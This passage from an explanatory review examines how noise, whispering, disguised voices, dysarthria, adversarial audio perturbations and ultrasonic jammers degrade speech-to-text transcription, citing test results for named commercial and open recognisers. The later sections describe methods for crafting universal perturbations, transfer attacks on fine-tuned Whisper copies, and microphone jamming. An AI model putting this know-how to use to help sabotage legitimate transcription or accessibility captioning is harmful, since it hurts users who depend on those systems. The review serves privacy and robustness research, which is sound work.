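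Recordings of real conversations produce far fewer failures than these sound libraries. Zolkepli searched several collections for two clear signs of failure, the same piece of text repeated six or more times in a row and words transcribed where a speech detector found no speech. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of noisy online videos, but in only 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones and 0.4% from conference calls. The search would have missed plausible invented phrases that overlapped speech, so the true rates could be higher.

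Other types of recogniser can invent words too. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives an example in which a stretch of noise interrupted the speech. The speaker was talking about birds that still look like a dinosaur, but the output had "her" in place of "birds" and ended before "dinosaur". A language model classified this as a hallucination, although "her" could also be a mishearing of "birds".

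There is little evidence on commercial services. In autumn 2026, Mansoor and colleagues sent ten clips of silence or background noise to two of OpenAI's hosted versions of Whisper. Whisper-1, which takes complete files, returned text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the live version, returned none for any. When the researchers used a speech detector to filter out segments without speech, Whisper-1 also returned no text for the clips, but it missed some whispered words.

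In *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR*, Ramirez, Chkhetiani and colleagues (2024) report that AssemblyAI's service produced 90% less invented text than Whisper on ambient noise. They work for AssemblyAI, which has since released newer models. The ten clips in the 2026 test contained no tapping, so it is still unknown whether taps would make the live version of Whisper write something.

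## Whispered, disguised and otherwise altered voices

Speakers can whisper, sing, mumble or put on a funny voice instead of adding noise. This can spoil the transcript of their own words, but not of what other people say.

### What each alteration does to the sound

*SafeSpeaker*, a paper on disguising voices (Haire, Iravantchi and colleagues, 2026), describes the standard account of speech production. The vocal folds vibrate and produce a buzz, and the rate of vibration sets the pitch. The throat, mouth and nose filter the buzz, strengthening some frequencies, called formants. Moving the tongue, jaw and lips shifts the formants, turning the same buzz into different vowels.

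A whisper replaces the buzz of the vocal folds with breath noise. The noise passes through the same vocal tract, so the formants remain and the vowels stay distinct. Pairs such as "sip" and "zip" become harder to tell apart, because the main difference between "s" and "z" is whether the vocal folds vibrate. A whisper is also much quieter. If it is 15 dB weaker than the speaker's normal voice, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB drops to 5 dB.

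Falsetto keeps the buzz but raises its pitch. The buzz has energy only at the pitch frequency and its multiples. At a pitch of 100 Hz, that means 100, 200, 300 Hz and so on, so some energy is always close to a formant. At a pitch of 400 Hz, the energy is at 400, 800, 1,200 Hz and so on, and a formant at 600 Hz falls in a gap. The recogniser then has less evidence about which vowel was spoken. Many women and children have naturally high voices, though, so a recogniser trained on varied speech should cope with a moderate rise in pitch.

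Simple pitch-shifting software multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which moves the formants as well as the pitch. A factor of 1.5 moves a 500 Hz formant to 750 Hz, which may make the vowel sound like a different one. In informal trials, Haire and colleagues found speech completely unintelligible at factors below 0.1 and largely unintelligible above 1.9. These limits are plausible because audio sampled 16,000 times a second holds frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. A factor of 0.1 squeezes the whole voice below 800 Hz, and a factor of 1.9 pushes everything above about 4,200 Hz out of the recording, including much of the hiss of an "s".

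Pinching the nose mainly affects "m", "n" and "ng", which need air to flow through the nose. They come out closer to "b", "d" and "g", so "Move the Leeds delivery" begins with something like "boove". A speech-to-text service can easily correct that word from context, but it may not be able to tell "Mo" from "Bo". A pen or a sweet in the mouth affects more sounds, because it gets in the way of the tongue and can stop the lips from closing for "p", "b" and "m".

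Singing stretches the vowels and makes the pitch follow a tune. A word that normally takes 400 milliseconds might last two seconds, nearly all of it vowel, so its length and rhythm no longer help to identify it.

Mumbling is different because it removes information from the speech itself. The tongue and lips move less, vowels drift towards "uh", and consonants weaken or disappear. If "seventh" and "eleventh" are pronounced the same, no microphone or filter can separate them, and people listening in the room also have to guess.

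### The same passage spoken and whispered

Of these alterations, whispering has the best evidence. For the EARS recordings, made in a soundproofed studio, 107 people aged 18 to 75 read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Mansoor and colleagues sent 428 clips of each kind to their eleven systems in autumn 2026.

| System | Normal WER | Whispered WER | Whispered words missing | Speakers with a whispered WER of 20% or more |
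|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0 |
| ElevenLabs | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Meta | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0 |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Deepgram | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1 |
| AssemblyAI 3.6 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 17 |
| AssemblyAI 3.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 16 |
| Whisper, self-hosted | 1.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 20 |
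| Zoom | 0.9% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 45 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.1% | 32.0% | 30.6% | 56 |

Six systems left out fewer than 2% of the whispered words. Zoom, Qwen3-ASR and the two AssemblyAI models left out 7–31%. The self-hosted Whisper left out 10.4%, although it had missed few words in the team's own whispered messages, a small test with one voice that understated the risk.

Nearly all of the added errors were missing words. Zoom left out 23.3% of whispered words and got only 1.3% wrong. An unclear word often produces a wrong guess, so the low rate of wrong words suggests that some systems never treated the whisper as speech.

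Results also varied widely between speakers. Zoom's WER was below 20% for 62 of the 107 people and 20% or higher for the other 45. Part of this variation may be because some people whisper with a forceful hiss and others barely audibly. Whispering is therefore an unreliable way to stay out of a Zoom transcript, and it would hardly work at all against Gemini.

Speech-to-text services might transcribe a whisper less accurately in an office than in a sound-proofed studio, because a whisper is quiet compared with the room's noise. Mansoor and colleagues didn't combine whispering with babble or a distant microphone. The systems' training data may also have included the famous passage.

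### Equal scores in quiet, different scores in a whisper

The team's own recordings don't use the famous passage, but they include only one speaker and 16 whispered messages. On those messages, Zoom had a WER of 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe had 8.8%. A buyer who compared them only in quiet would have missed this gap, because their WERs there were 7.4% and 7.3%. Zoom left out 28% of the whispered words, compared with 1% for GPT-Live-Transcribe.

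Zoom's errors were concentrated in a few of the 16 messages. Five had a WER of at least 50%, including two that Zoom lost almost entirely. GPT-Live-Transcribe's WER was below 50% on every message. Zoom also did worse across the 107 EARS speakers, with a WER of 25.0% compared with 2.1% for GPT-Live-Transcribe, so the difference between the services does not depend on one person's whisper.

Changing the delay setting from "low" to "minimal" raised GPT-Live-Transcribe's WER here too, from 8.8% to 13.6% on the team's whispered messages and from 2.1% to 4.0% on EARS.

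The systems' error rates also differed more for whispered speech than for ordinary speech. Every system had a WER below 30% on 67 of the 73 quiet messages, but at least one system was above 30% on 13 of the 16 whispered messages.

### Words lost before the model hears them

Mansoor and colleagues ran their own copy of Whisper with two configurations of the Silero voice activity detector (VAD) to test whether whispered words disappeared before recognition.

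In the first version, Silero only set the points where the recording was cut. In the second, it also discarded audio it classified as silence. It started sending audio when its estimated probability of speech exceeded 0.5, included the preceding 96 milliseconds, and stopped after about half a second of apparent silence.

The word error rate on the 16 whispered messages rose from 10.1% in the first version to 51.4% in the second. Missing words rose from 1.8% to 44.6%, which accounts for the whole increase. Both versions used the same recordings and the same recognition model, Whisper. The model could transcribe most of the whispered words when it received them, so discarding audio before recognition caused the loss.

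The effect also appeared with the EARS speakers, whose WER on whispered speech rose from 11.5% to 38.3%. The number of people with a whispered-speech WER of 20% or more rose from 20 to 62.

A developer who tested only normal speech would have missed the problem. On the team's quiet messages, the version that discarded audio had a slightly lower WER (8.0% instead of 8.3%). It also stopped Whisper from writing stray text on recordings without speech, which had happened on six of ten clips. But the same filtering that removes taps and silence can also remove a quiet speaker's words.

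Lowering the detector's threshold recovered few words, and even at 0.2 the whispered WER was 41.1%. When TEN replaced Silero as the detector that discarded audio, the whispered WER was 10.7%, almost the same as when Whisper received everything. TEN classified 79% of the short windows of whispered audio as speech, compared with only 37% for Silero. However, TEN also passes on more background conversation.

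The researchers then looked for the same fault in the four systems that lost the most words on the team's whispered messages:

- Qwen3-ASR ran on the team's own server, which had a separate speech detector. With a lower threshold and a longer wait before ending a segment, missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. The change did not raise the WER on normal speech or produce text on silent clips. The poor Qwen3-ASR figures in the EARS table come from the default detector, so they say little about the model itself.
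- For Zoom, extending the silence that ends a segment from 600 milliseconds to five seconds lowered missing words from 27.6% to 21.2%, so most of the loss remained.
- The two AssemblyAI models still left out 22.7% and 25.7% of the words with end-of-turn detection turned off.

Zoom and AssemblyAI may have another speech detector that customers can't adjust, or their models may handle whispers badly. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

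In a second Whisper deployment, turning off one speech filter did not remove all filtering. With Silero filtering audio on the user's computer, the WER for whispered speech was 80.7%, and two of the 16 messages never reached the server. Turning Silero off lowered the WER only to 61.1%. The server's own speech detection was still running, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

### Emotional speech and accents

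Results for people with strong accents or excited voices show how much a voice can affect a transcript without any background noise, even when the speaker isn't trying to defeat the recogniser.

Ayllon and colleagues tested systems on 620 emotional clips from online videos, about 50 minutes of speech in total. Each of the ten leading systems had a higher word error rate (WER) on excited and amused speech than on angry or fearful speech, by 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points. ElevenLabs' Scribe had a WER of 7.8% on the excited clips and 4.2% on the angry and fearful ones, while Qwen3-ASR had 9.3% and 4.4%. On sad, pained, anxious or bored speech, the ten systems had WERs from 7.7% to 11.8%.

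So a raised or emotional voice doesn't always make recognition harder. The researchers suggest that training data contain too little joyful speech, and that laughter and joy change pronunciation more than anger does. Laughter also interrupts words with bursts of breath. But the clips may differ in other ways, since an amused person in an online video may have other people laughing nearby, while an angry one may be speaking alone to a camera. As with the noise and music clips, the speakers and words differ between groups, and there is no neutral reading for comparison.

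The accent test used about an hour of audio, made up of ten clips for each of 23 accents. The ten leading systems had WERs between 4.4% and 7.0% on native English, and between 6.6% and 13.0% on varieties such as Indian, Nigerian and Filipino English, which Ayllon and colleagues group as second-language English. Among the systems they single out, the gap between native and all non-native speech ranged from 2.2 percentage points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.0 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro.

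These figures have the same weakness as the emotion results, because the speakers, words and recordings all differ between accents. Ten clips per accent are also too few to rank individual accents. The researchers think training data dominated by native speech probably causes the gap, but they did not test this by training models on different data.

The evidence does not show that putting on an accent disrupts transcription. An imitation may change a few well-known vowels but leave the speaker's usual rhythm and grammar alone. When the reader for Mansoor and colleagues switched accents, the messages labelled mostly South Asian had about the same WER as the others. But most of them were fan messages, which were apparently easier to transcribe, so an effect of accent could have gone unnoticed.

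### Dysarthric speech

Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders in which nervous system damage impairs control of the speech muscles. Alsayegh and Masood list its effects as imprecise consonants, distorted vowels, unusual rhythm and intonation, too much sound through the nose, and a varying rate of speech. Several of these are changes that a person might also make on purpose.

Their test, on 17 and 18 September 2025, used 732 utterances by eight people. Five had cerebral palsy and three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves that control movement. The researchers excluded utterances of one or two words and grouped the speakers by the severity labels that came with the recordings.

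| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

These figures average the WER of each utterance, capped at 100% so that a few very long wrong outputs can't dominate. Most services made few errors when dysarthria was mild, but even the best had a WER above 50% when it was severe. GPT-4o and Gemini can use general knowledge to guess at unclear words, but with their default settings they did no better than ordinary recognisers on severely dysarthric speech. Context seems to help only when enough of the words are clear.

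The two Deepgram services returned no text for a few severe utterances. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini sometimes wrote in a language other than English, and instructing these two models to transcribe verbatim helped mainly by stopping this.

Error rates varied widely among speakers with the same severity label. Averaged across the services, the WER was 49.3% for one severe speaker and 77.5% for another. Only four of the eight people had severe dysarthria, and they didn't all read the same prompts, so the averages are rough. OpenAI and Google have released newer transcription models since the test.

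The results make it plausible that heavy mumbling or a full mouth could ruin a transcript, because both blur consonants in a similar way. They can't show how much mumbling it would take, because a healthy speaker who mumbles keeps normal control of breath and rhythm and may pronounce the important words clearly out of habit.

### Falsetto, singing and funny voices

None of the three studies above reports error rates for falsetto, singing, a pinched nose or an object in the mouth. The way each alters speech suggests a rough order of harm to transcription, though testing could easily overturn it. A pinched nose should do the least harm because it affects only a few consonants. Moderate falsetto should also do little. A full mouth or heavy mumbling should do more because it affects nearly every word. Singing is the hardest to predict because it can be slow and clear or fast and slurred.

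A test of these voices should vary their order between speakers, because altered voices are tiring to produce. Someone who hasn't seen the script should also write down what they hear. If that listener misses half the words too, the voice is useless for a private conversation, even if the service transcribes it badly.

Software pitch shifting is easier to test, because it can be applied to existing recordings to compare the same speech before and after. It is harder to use in practice. The software can change a speaker's voice on a call before the other side receives it, but a phone recording from across a table picks up the natural voice.

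### Hiding the speaker without hiding the words

People often disguise their voices to avoid being identified, which can be done without making the transcript bad. Haire and colleagues built SafeSpeaker to hide a speaker's identity while keeping the words usable. It runs on a chip that costs about three dollars and sits between a microphone and a smart speaker, where it changes the voice before the recording goes to the manufacturer.

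SafeSpeaker splits the sound into six overlapping frequency bands. It multiplies the frequencies in each band by a different factor and adds the results together. In the main evaluation, the factors range from 0.14 to 1.44. This shifts the formants, whose usual positions help make a voice recognisable.

To choose the bands and factors, a program tried many combinations and gave each a score for privacy and a score for usability. The privacy score is based on the equal error rate of a speaker-verification model, which judges whether two recordings have the same speaker. This is the rate at which the model accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one. At 0.5, the model does no better than guessing, so the privacy score is at its maximum of 1. The usability score depends on the WER, written as a fraction:

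- Up to a WER of 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.25 × WER.
- Above 0.2, the score is 1.9 − 4.75 × WER.

For usability, a word error rate (WER) of 0.2 scores 0.95, a WER of 0.3 scores 0.475 and a WER of 0.4 scores 0. A disguise that garbles 40% of the words therefore scores 0 even if it hides the speaker perfectly. Someone trying to spoil a transcript would want a high WER.

Four separate searches produced best total scores between 1.76 and 1.85 out of 2. Since neither the privacy score nor the usability score can exceed 1, both must have been at least 0.76 in every case. For usability, that means a WER of at most 24%.

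On the small samples of read sentences used in the search, an open recogniser made fewer than one error for every four words, while the verification model was poor at identifying the speaker. The search kept the settings that scored highest on those samples, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on other speech.

Haire and colleagues state that SafeSpeaker does not protect spoken content. If someone says "Move the Leeds delivery to the seventh" through the system and it works as intended, the transcript will contain the town and the date. If speakers give their own name or address, the words identify them whatever the voice sounds like. The designers also accept that the processing makes speech less natural and less intelligible, because they intend the output for machines rather than human listeners. This makes SafeSpeaker poorly suited to anyone who wants people to understand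 a conversation but software to miss it.

Whispering can have a similarly mixed effect. An accent classifier that Mansoor and colleagues ran on their reader's recordings labelled 62% of the spoken stretches and 98% of the whispered ones as US English. Whispering seems to have kept the classifier from detecting the reader's changes of accent, but several services still transcribed more than 90% of the whispered words correctly.

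## Audio engineered to defeat speech recognition

Everyday sounds have to be fairly loud to ruin a transcript. An engineer with a copy of the recognition model can ruin one with much quieter sound, because software can calculate which small changes to a recording will make that model transcribe it wrongly. Much of this advantage can disappear when the model belongs to someone else and the speech is live.

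### Goals and access

Researchers call this kind of interference an "attack" even when people use it to protect their own speech. If x is a recording, δ the change made to it, y the correct transcript and f the recogniser, an untargeted attack needs only f(x + δ) ≠ y, while a targeted attack needs f(x + δ) = t for one chosen text t. For example, an untargeted attack could turn "Move the Leeds delivery to the seventh" into nonsense, while a targeted attack could turn it into "Cancel the Leeds delivery", which is much harder.

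Taken literally, the definition of an untargeted attack counts a single wrong word in the transcript as a success. Studies therefore set their own thresholds, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a "white-box" attack, they have its internal weights and can calculate how any change to the audio affects the output. In a "black-box" attack, they lack the weights but may still be able to send audio to the service and read the text it returns. Someone worried about a stranger's notetaker usually has neither the weights nor a way to test audio on the service.

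### How software finds the change

An untargeted attack with full access solves this problem:

Choose δ to make loss(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, with no sample of δ larger than ε.

The loss grows as the model gives the correct transcript a lower probability. For a targeted attack, the software instead minimizes loss(f(x + δ), t). The limit ε keeps the change quiet.

In projected gradient descent, the software starts with a small or zero change and calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each audio sample would increase the loss. It moves every sample a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats the process.

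A rough calculation shows why engineered audio is so much more harmful than random noise of the same amplitude. One second of audio has n = 16,000 samples. Suppose each sample can change the loss by the same small amount g per unit of amplitude. If the software moves every sample by ε in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by n × g × ε. Random noise moves about half the samples the wrong way, so most of the effects cancel out and the typical change is only √n × g × ε. The engineered change therefore has √16,000, or about 126, times the effect. In a real model, some samples matter more than others and the effects don't simply add up, but the engineered change is still much more harmful.

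In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) kept the computed change at least 27 dB below the speech, so no audio sample could shift by more than about 4.5% of the speech's typical amplitude.

Calculating a change for one recording requires the whole recording in advance, so this method doesn't work on live speech. Engineers can instead look for a universal perturbation, a single δ that raises the average loss over many recordings. They prepare it once and add it to anything a speaker says.

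### Random and learned noise at equal strength

The closest like-for-like comparison of random and optimised noise is *Private Speech Adversaries*, a 2019 MIT student project by Chai, Illandara and Yan. They used DeepSpeech, an open recogniser to which they had full access. They made one second of random noise with sample values between −120 and 120, then optimised a one-second universal perturbation with a peak of 119 to try to make DeepSpeech output nothing. The speech reached values of 18,000. They repeated each sound over 1,680 test recordings of American English sentences.

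A second perturbation of similar strength aimed to make DeepSpeech as uncertain as possible about every letter.

| Average result | Random noise | Learned, aiming for silence | Learned, aiming for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edit distance | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Length of transcript | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.23 |

Edit distance and transcript length are both relative to the length of DeepSpeech's transcript of the clean audio. An edit distance of 0.28 means 28 character edits for every 100 characters in that transcript. The perturbation that aimed for silence left transcripts 12% as long as the originals. Deleting the other 88% of the characters gives a distance of 0.88, so missing text accounts for almost all of the edit distance. The other perturbation produced about the same edit distance by making DeepSpeech write the wrong letters.

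The comparison is limited because DeepSpeech is old and full access is the easiest setting for an attacker. The scores also compare the noisy transcript with the clean-audio transcript instead of the correct text, so DeepSpeech's original mistakes count as correct. For example, its clean-audio transcript of one of the students' own recordings had "the corner or weaving" for "the corner store weaving". The learned sound was clearly audible, especially in pauses. Chai and colleagues made a quieter version by penalising the size of the change, but its edit distance fell to 0.65.

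*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer test on a better recogniser, the open model wav2vec 2.0. The researchers added sounds to a three-second stretch of each LibriSpeech sentence at an SNR of 20 dB. White noise changed the word error rate (WER) by no more than 0.2 percentage points from a baseline of about 2%. A universal perturbation raised the WER to between 10% and 19%, depending on which part of the sentence it covered.

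Both tests hold the strength of the sound constant, which favours engineered audio over ordinary noise, because someone with a radio can turn up the volume. In the autumn 2026 tests by Mansoor and colleagues, ordinary babble across a room pushed all eleven systems above 38%, and producing it required no knowledge of any of them. Random noise is also a poor substitute for babble, because it contains no speech that a recogniser could confuse with the speaker's.

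### Why a change may fail on another model

A change fitted to one model is based on that model's gradient. Another model has a different gradient, so the same change moves some samples in a harmless direction. In the simplified example above, if the two models agree on the harmful direction for a share s of the samples, the change keeps a fraction 2s − 1 of its effect. At 50% agreement, it has no more effect than random noise. At 55% agreement, it keeps a tenth of its effect, which is about 13 times the typical effect of random noise.

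Changes calculated on one model work much better against another when the two share a training history. Companies often fine-tune a public model, meaning that they train it further on their own data. Nafez and colleagues calculated changes on four public models, including two versions of Whisper, without sending any queries to copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. When they added the changes to speech given to the copies, average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, ranging from 68% to 110% across the twelve combinations of model and language. The weakness persisted even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

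A service built on a public model could therefore have the same weakness without its customers knowing. But the attack would be hard to use in a meeting, because the software calculated a separate change for each finished clip and added it digitally.

The same team reduced the damage by including such altered recordings in the fine-tuning. The average WER under attack fell to 27.8%, while the WER on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. Attackers who knew about the defence could partly get around it by training their own imitation of the protected model. Their altered recordings still produced WERs of 37–49% in Polish and Portuguese.

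An attack fitted to one model may have little effect on an unrelated one. Xie and colleagues fitted their attack to wav2vec 2.0 and tried it on HuBERT, which has a similar design and also works directly on raw audio. HuBERT's word error rate (WER) rose from about 2% to between 9% and 19%, roughly half the WER on wav2vec 2.0. Four versions of the attack each left Whisper-small's WER within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4% measured on unaltered audio.

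Whisper differs from wav2vec 2.0 in several ways that could explain this. It works from a spectrogram, it was trained on far more transcribed speech, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to fill in a damaged stretch. The test doesn't separate these possible causes, but it does show that a high error rate on one open model is very weak evidence of how an unknown commercial service will perform. Targeted attacks have even worse prospects, since Xie and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found them unlikely to transfer between real-world systems.

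### Kenansville and the removal of faint sounds

An earlier attack did not use the model's gradient. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues wanted to help people evade automatic monitoring of phone calls. They suspected that recognisers depend on faint components of speech that people barely use, so they removed those components instead of adding noise. The attack is named after a recording of "no evil" that a recogniser transcribed as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

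The software does the following:

1. It splits a recorded word into its component frequencies.
2. It deletes every component weaker than a threshold.
3. It rebuilds the word from what is left and sends it to the recogniser.
4. If the transcript is still correct, it raises the threshold. If the transcript is wrong, it lowers the threshold to preserve more of the sound.

Each query halves the range of possible thresholds, so the search needs at most 15 queries per word. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works, but this version does need the model's output.

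Abdullah and colleagues tested the attack on five systems, including two from Google and one from Facebook, using 1,000 common English words. Every system got at least 85% of the words wrong before the distortion reached the limit the researchers had set for intelligible speech. They took that limit from the average distortion of an old mobile-phone codec, software that compresses calls.

White noise did much worse in a small comparison. Added to 100 single-word recordings, it fooled Google's service on 35 of them, and the resulting audio had an average quality score of 1.06 on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (high). The researchers report only one noise condition, and the recordings lacked the sentence context that helps a service recover a word obscured by noise.

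In another test, the researchers altered a single speech sound, usually about 31 milliseconds long, in a whole sentence. Facebook's service transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". Google's was much less affected on average. This result doesn't show that a pen tap, which lasts about as long, could have the same effect. The software removed chosen components from a known speech sound, whereas a tap only adds noise.

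For people who can't query the system they want to fool, the researchers estimated how often words altered to fool one system would also fool another. Words made for Google's phone-call model had an estimated 78% chance of fooling its standard model. The estimate was 13% in the other direction, because the phone-call model was harder to fool. The researchers calculated both figures by counting how many altered words had at least as much distortion as the second system typically needed. They assumed, rather than measured, that those words would fool it.

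Many altered recordings still fooled the systems after being sent over a mobile network. In a listening test, 61 people transcribed a partly altered phone conversation lasting about a minute. Their average accuracy was 0.98 on the unaltered audio and 0.90 on the altered audio. The researchers reported no significant difference because the p-value, 0.024, was above their threshold of 0.01. It was below the more common threshold of 0.05, so the alterations may have made the speech slightly harder to understand.

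Kenansville is mainly of historical interest now, because the services it was tested on have changed since 2019. Like software pitch shifting, it also can't change a voice that a phone on the table picks up directly.

### AudioShield on four commercial services

*Whispering Under the Eaves*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes AudioShield, a tool meant to protect ordinary calls from unfamiliar transcription services. In the paper's scenario, someone intercepts large numbers of calls and transcribes them automatically. The speaker knows nothing about the recogniser and can't query it. The software has to work while the speaker is talking, and the person at the other end still has to understand the speech.

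Earlier universal perturbations added so much noise that the speech sounded harsh. AudioShield instead changes a compressed description of the speech. It uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that turns audio into a set of numbers and a decoder D that turns the numbers back into audio. The protected speech is:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

The same δ works for any speech, and each of its values lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The decoder has learned to produce speech, so its output sounds more like an altered voice than a voice with added hiss.

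The designers trained δ on 500 short recordings, using an open model called DeepSpeech 2 in place of the unknown service. They trained it to push DeepSpeech 2 towards a fixed phrase such as "open the door", whatever the person had said. They also trained δ to carry features of that phrase as spoken audio, in the hope that other recognisers would respond to them too. Without this second part of the training, the success rate on iFlytek and Alibaba was only around 55%. The protection counted as a success if the service's transcript had a character error rate of at least 50%, whether or not it contained the phrase.

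The main test sent 2,000 recordings, each one to five seconds long, digitally to four commercial services. The last column gives the best result among three earlier universal attacks.

| Service | WER, unaltered | WER, AudioShield | Success rate, AudioShield | Success rate, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.1% | 90.1% | 90.55% | 62.67% |
| Amazon | 2.6% | 82.5% | 77.75% | 50.31% |
| iFlytek | 3.4% | 88.8% | 80.10% | 74.60% |
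| Alibaba | 3.0% | 87.7% | 81.05% | 63.76% |

AudioShield also succeeded on 85% of recordings against Whisper large-v3. It transferred much better than Xie and colleagues' attack did to Whisper-small, but Xie's team kept its changes to the audio 20 dB below the speech, while AudioShield rebuilds the whole voice without such a limit.

All the figures in the table come from the phrase "open the door", which favors AudioShield. When the designers tried ten phrases on iFlytek, AudioShield's success rate ranged from 56% to 82%, with an average of 70.6%. One rival, AdvDDoS, averaged 60.8%, but "open the door" was its worst phrase, at 39.9%. AudioShield leads AdvDDoS by 40 points on that phrase but by 10 on average, and it trails by 25 points on "take a picture".

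The designers also excluded recordings for which a service returned nothing, treating them as anomalies, though someone trying to hide a conversation would count an empty transcript as a success. A small test with voice assistants has the same problem because it counted silence as a failure. One noisy rival scored zero out of ten on Amazon's Alexa at every distance because Alexa didn't respond to it.

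### Sound quality and live use

AudioShield's speech sounds far from natural. It scored 2.45 on an automatic quality measure that runs from 1 to 5, while unaltered speech scored 3.99. Forty-nine listeners rated it 2.91 out of 5 on average, and rated the three rivals between 1.16 and 1.56. These ratings measure how the audio sounds, not how many words people understood.

In a live test, the software ran on a laptop and fooled each of the four services on eight or nine of ten clips. It delayed the speech by 409 milliseconds, which can be enough to make people on a call talk over each other. When the designers sent the speech through a Zoom call and transcribed the recording at the other end, the success rate was 80%. Success also varied with the voice, averaging 84%, 75% and 68% for the three speakers in a further test.

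The protected speech worked less reliably when played through a loudspeaker. At 10 centimetres, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant failed on all ten clips, and Alexa failed on four. At 50 centimetres, Siri failed on eight, Google Assistant on five and Alexa on three. The designers played each clip three times and kept the result most favourable to AudioShield, so a single playback would probably be less effective.

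The loudspeaker test also used only the altered voice. In a conversation across a table, the recorder would also pick up the natural voice, 409 milliseconds before the altered one, so AudioShield suits calls but not in-person conversations.

The service pages that the paper cites date from July 2024, so the tests probably used versions that are now about two years old. *IO-RAE* (2026) provides newer evidence using a different method. It altered 50 recordings that Google's service had transcribed correctly and reports a 100% success rate. The alterations are reversible, and the service transcribed the restored recordings correctly, which could help someone who wants to store speech safely and recover it later. However, fifty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, and Google's was the only commercial service tested.

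### Masking speech as it happens

To protect a conversation in a room, a device has to play a sound that reaches the recorder at the same time as the voice. But by the time the software has heard a word and calculated a suitable sound, the speaker has moved on to the next words.

Neural Voice Camouflage, which Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick published in 2022, tries to solve this by using only the audio of the speech so far to generate a sound for the stretch about to come. Xie and colleagues rebuilt the generator as a baseline for their own system and tested it on wav2vec 2.0. At 20 dB it produced word error rates between 2% and 12%, compared with 2% on clean speech. The original may perform better than the rebuilt version, but these figures give little reason to expect it to stop a modern service from transcribing speech.

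The Semantic Gambit system predicts the speaker's next words. It transcribes one to four seconds of speech and uses a language model to predict a likely continuation. A generator then uses the audio and the text to produce three seconds of interference.

Semantic Gambit reached a word error rate (WER) of 35.6% after listening for one second and responding with no delay, but it takes an average of 0.6 seconds to produce the sound. The WER was 16.3% with a half-second delay and 18.9% with a one-second delay, compared with 14.9% and 17.2% for a universal perturbation, which doesn't need to listen at all. After two seconds of listening, the gap was wider, with about 20% for Semantic Gambit and about 10.5% for the universal perturbation.

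The predicted words help the attack, but probably not because the predictions are correct. When the researchers gave the generator the recogniser's own transcript of the next three seconds, the word error rate in the main condition was only 23.5%. They mixed everything digitally, so it is not yet known whether the attack works when played through a loudspeaker in a room. They also trained the generator with full access to the recogniser, and the attack had almost no effect on Whisper-small.

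MyBabble masks speech more simply, with babble personalised to the speaker. This could make the babble harder to remove, since filters separate voices by their differences. The mask doesn't depend on the gradient of any particular recogniser, so there is less concern about whether it will work on others. However, people in the room have to put up with the noise. A fair test would have to show that personalised babble disrupts recognition more than ordinary babble at the same volume.

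### Ultrasonic jammers

An ultrasonic jammer tries to spare the people in the room by playing sound above the range of human hearing. It relies on a flaw in microphones. A perfect microphone would produce a signal proportional to the sound pressure s. A real one also adds a small amount of the square:

output = a × s + b × s²

Suppose a jammer plays tones at 25,000 and 26,000 Hz. Squaring their sum multiplies the tones together, which produces new tones at their sum and difference frequencies. The difference is 1,000 Hz, in the middle of the speech range. The recorder filters out frequencies too high to store but keeps the 1,000 Hz tone as if somebody had played it aloud. If the jammer replaces one of the original tones with a suitable band of ultrasonic noise, it can fill the recording with noise that is audible on playback but not in the room. *DolphinAttack* used the same effect to send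 voice commands.

The jammer therefore attacks the microphone and requires no knowledge of the recognition model. Its noise is already in the recording when the service receives it, so unlike most adversarial audio, it doesn't depend on which service is used. Its effect does vary with the microphone, the distance and the direction, and anything that blocks ultrasound more than it blocks speech, such as a pocket, could also weaken it.

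Researchers at the University of Chicago reported in 2020 that their jamming bracelet blocked over 87% of the words spoken around it. That figure predates current phones and transcription services, and newer microphones or recognisers could lower it. A jammer also affects every susceptible microphone nearby, including the one in a phone that a deaf person is using for captions.

The company Deveillance has promoted a jammer called Spectre I, but it is unconfirmed whether the product has shipped or been independently tested. A buyer would need to know how many words a specific speech-to-text service still transcribes from a specific recorder, at several distances and when the jammer has no direct line to the recorder. The bracelet's result doesn't establish this for a different device.

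### Everyday and engineered interference compared

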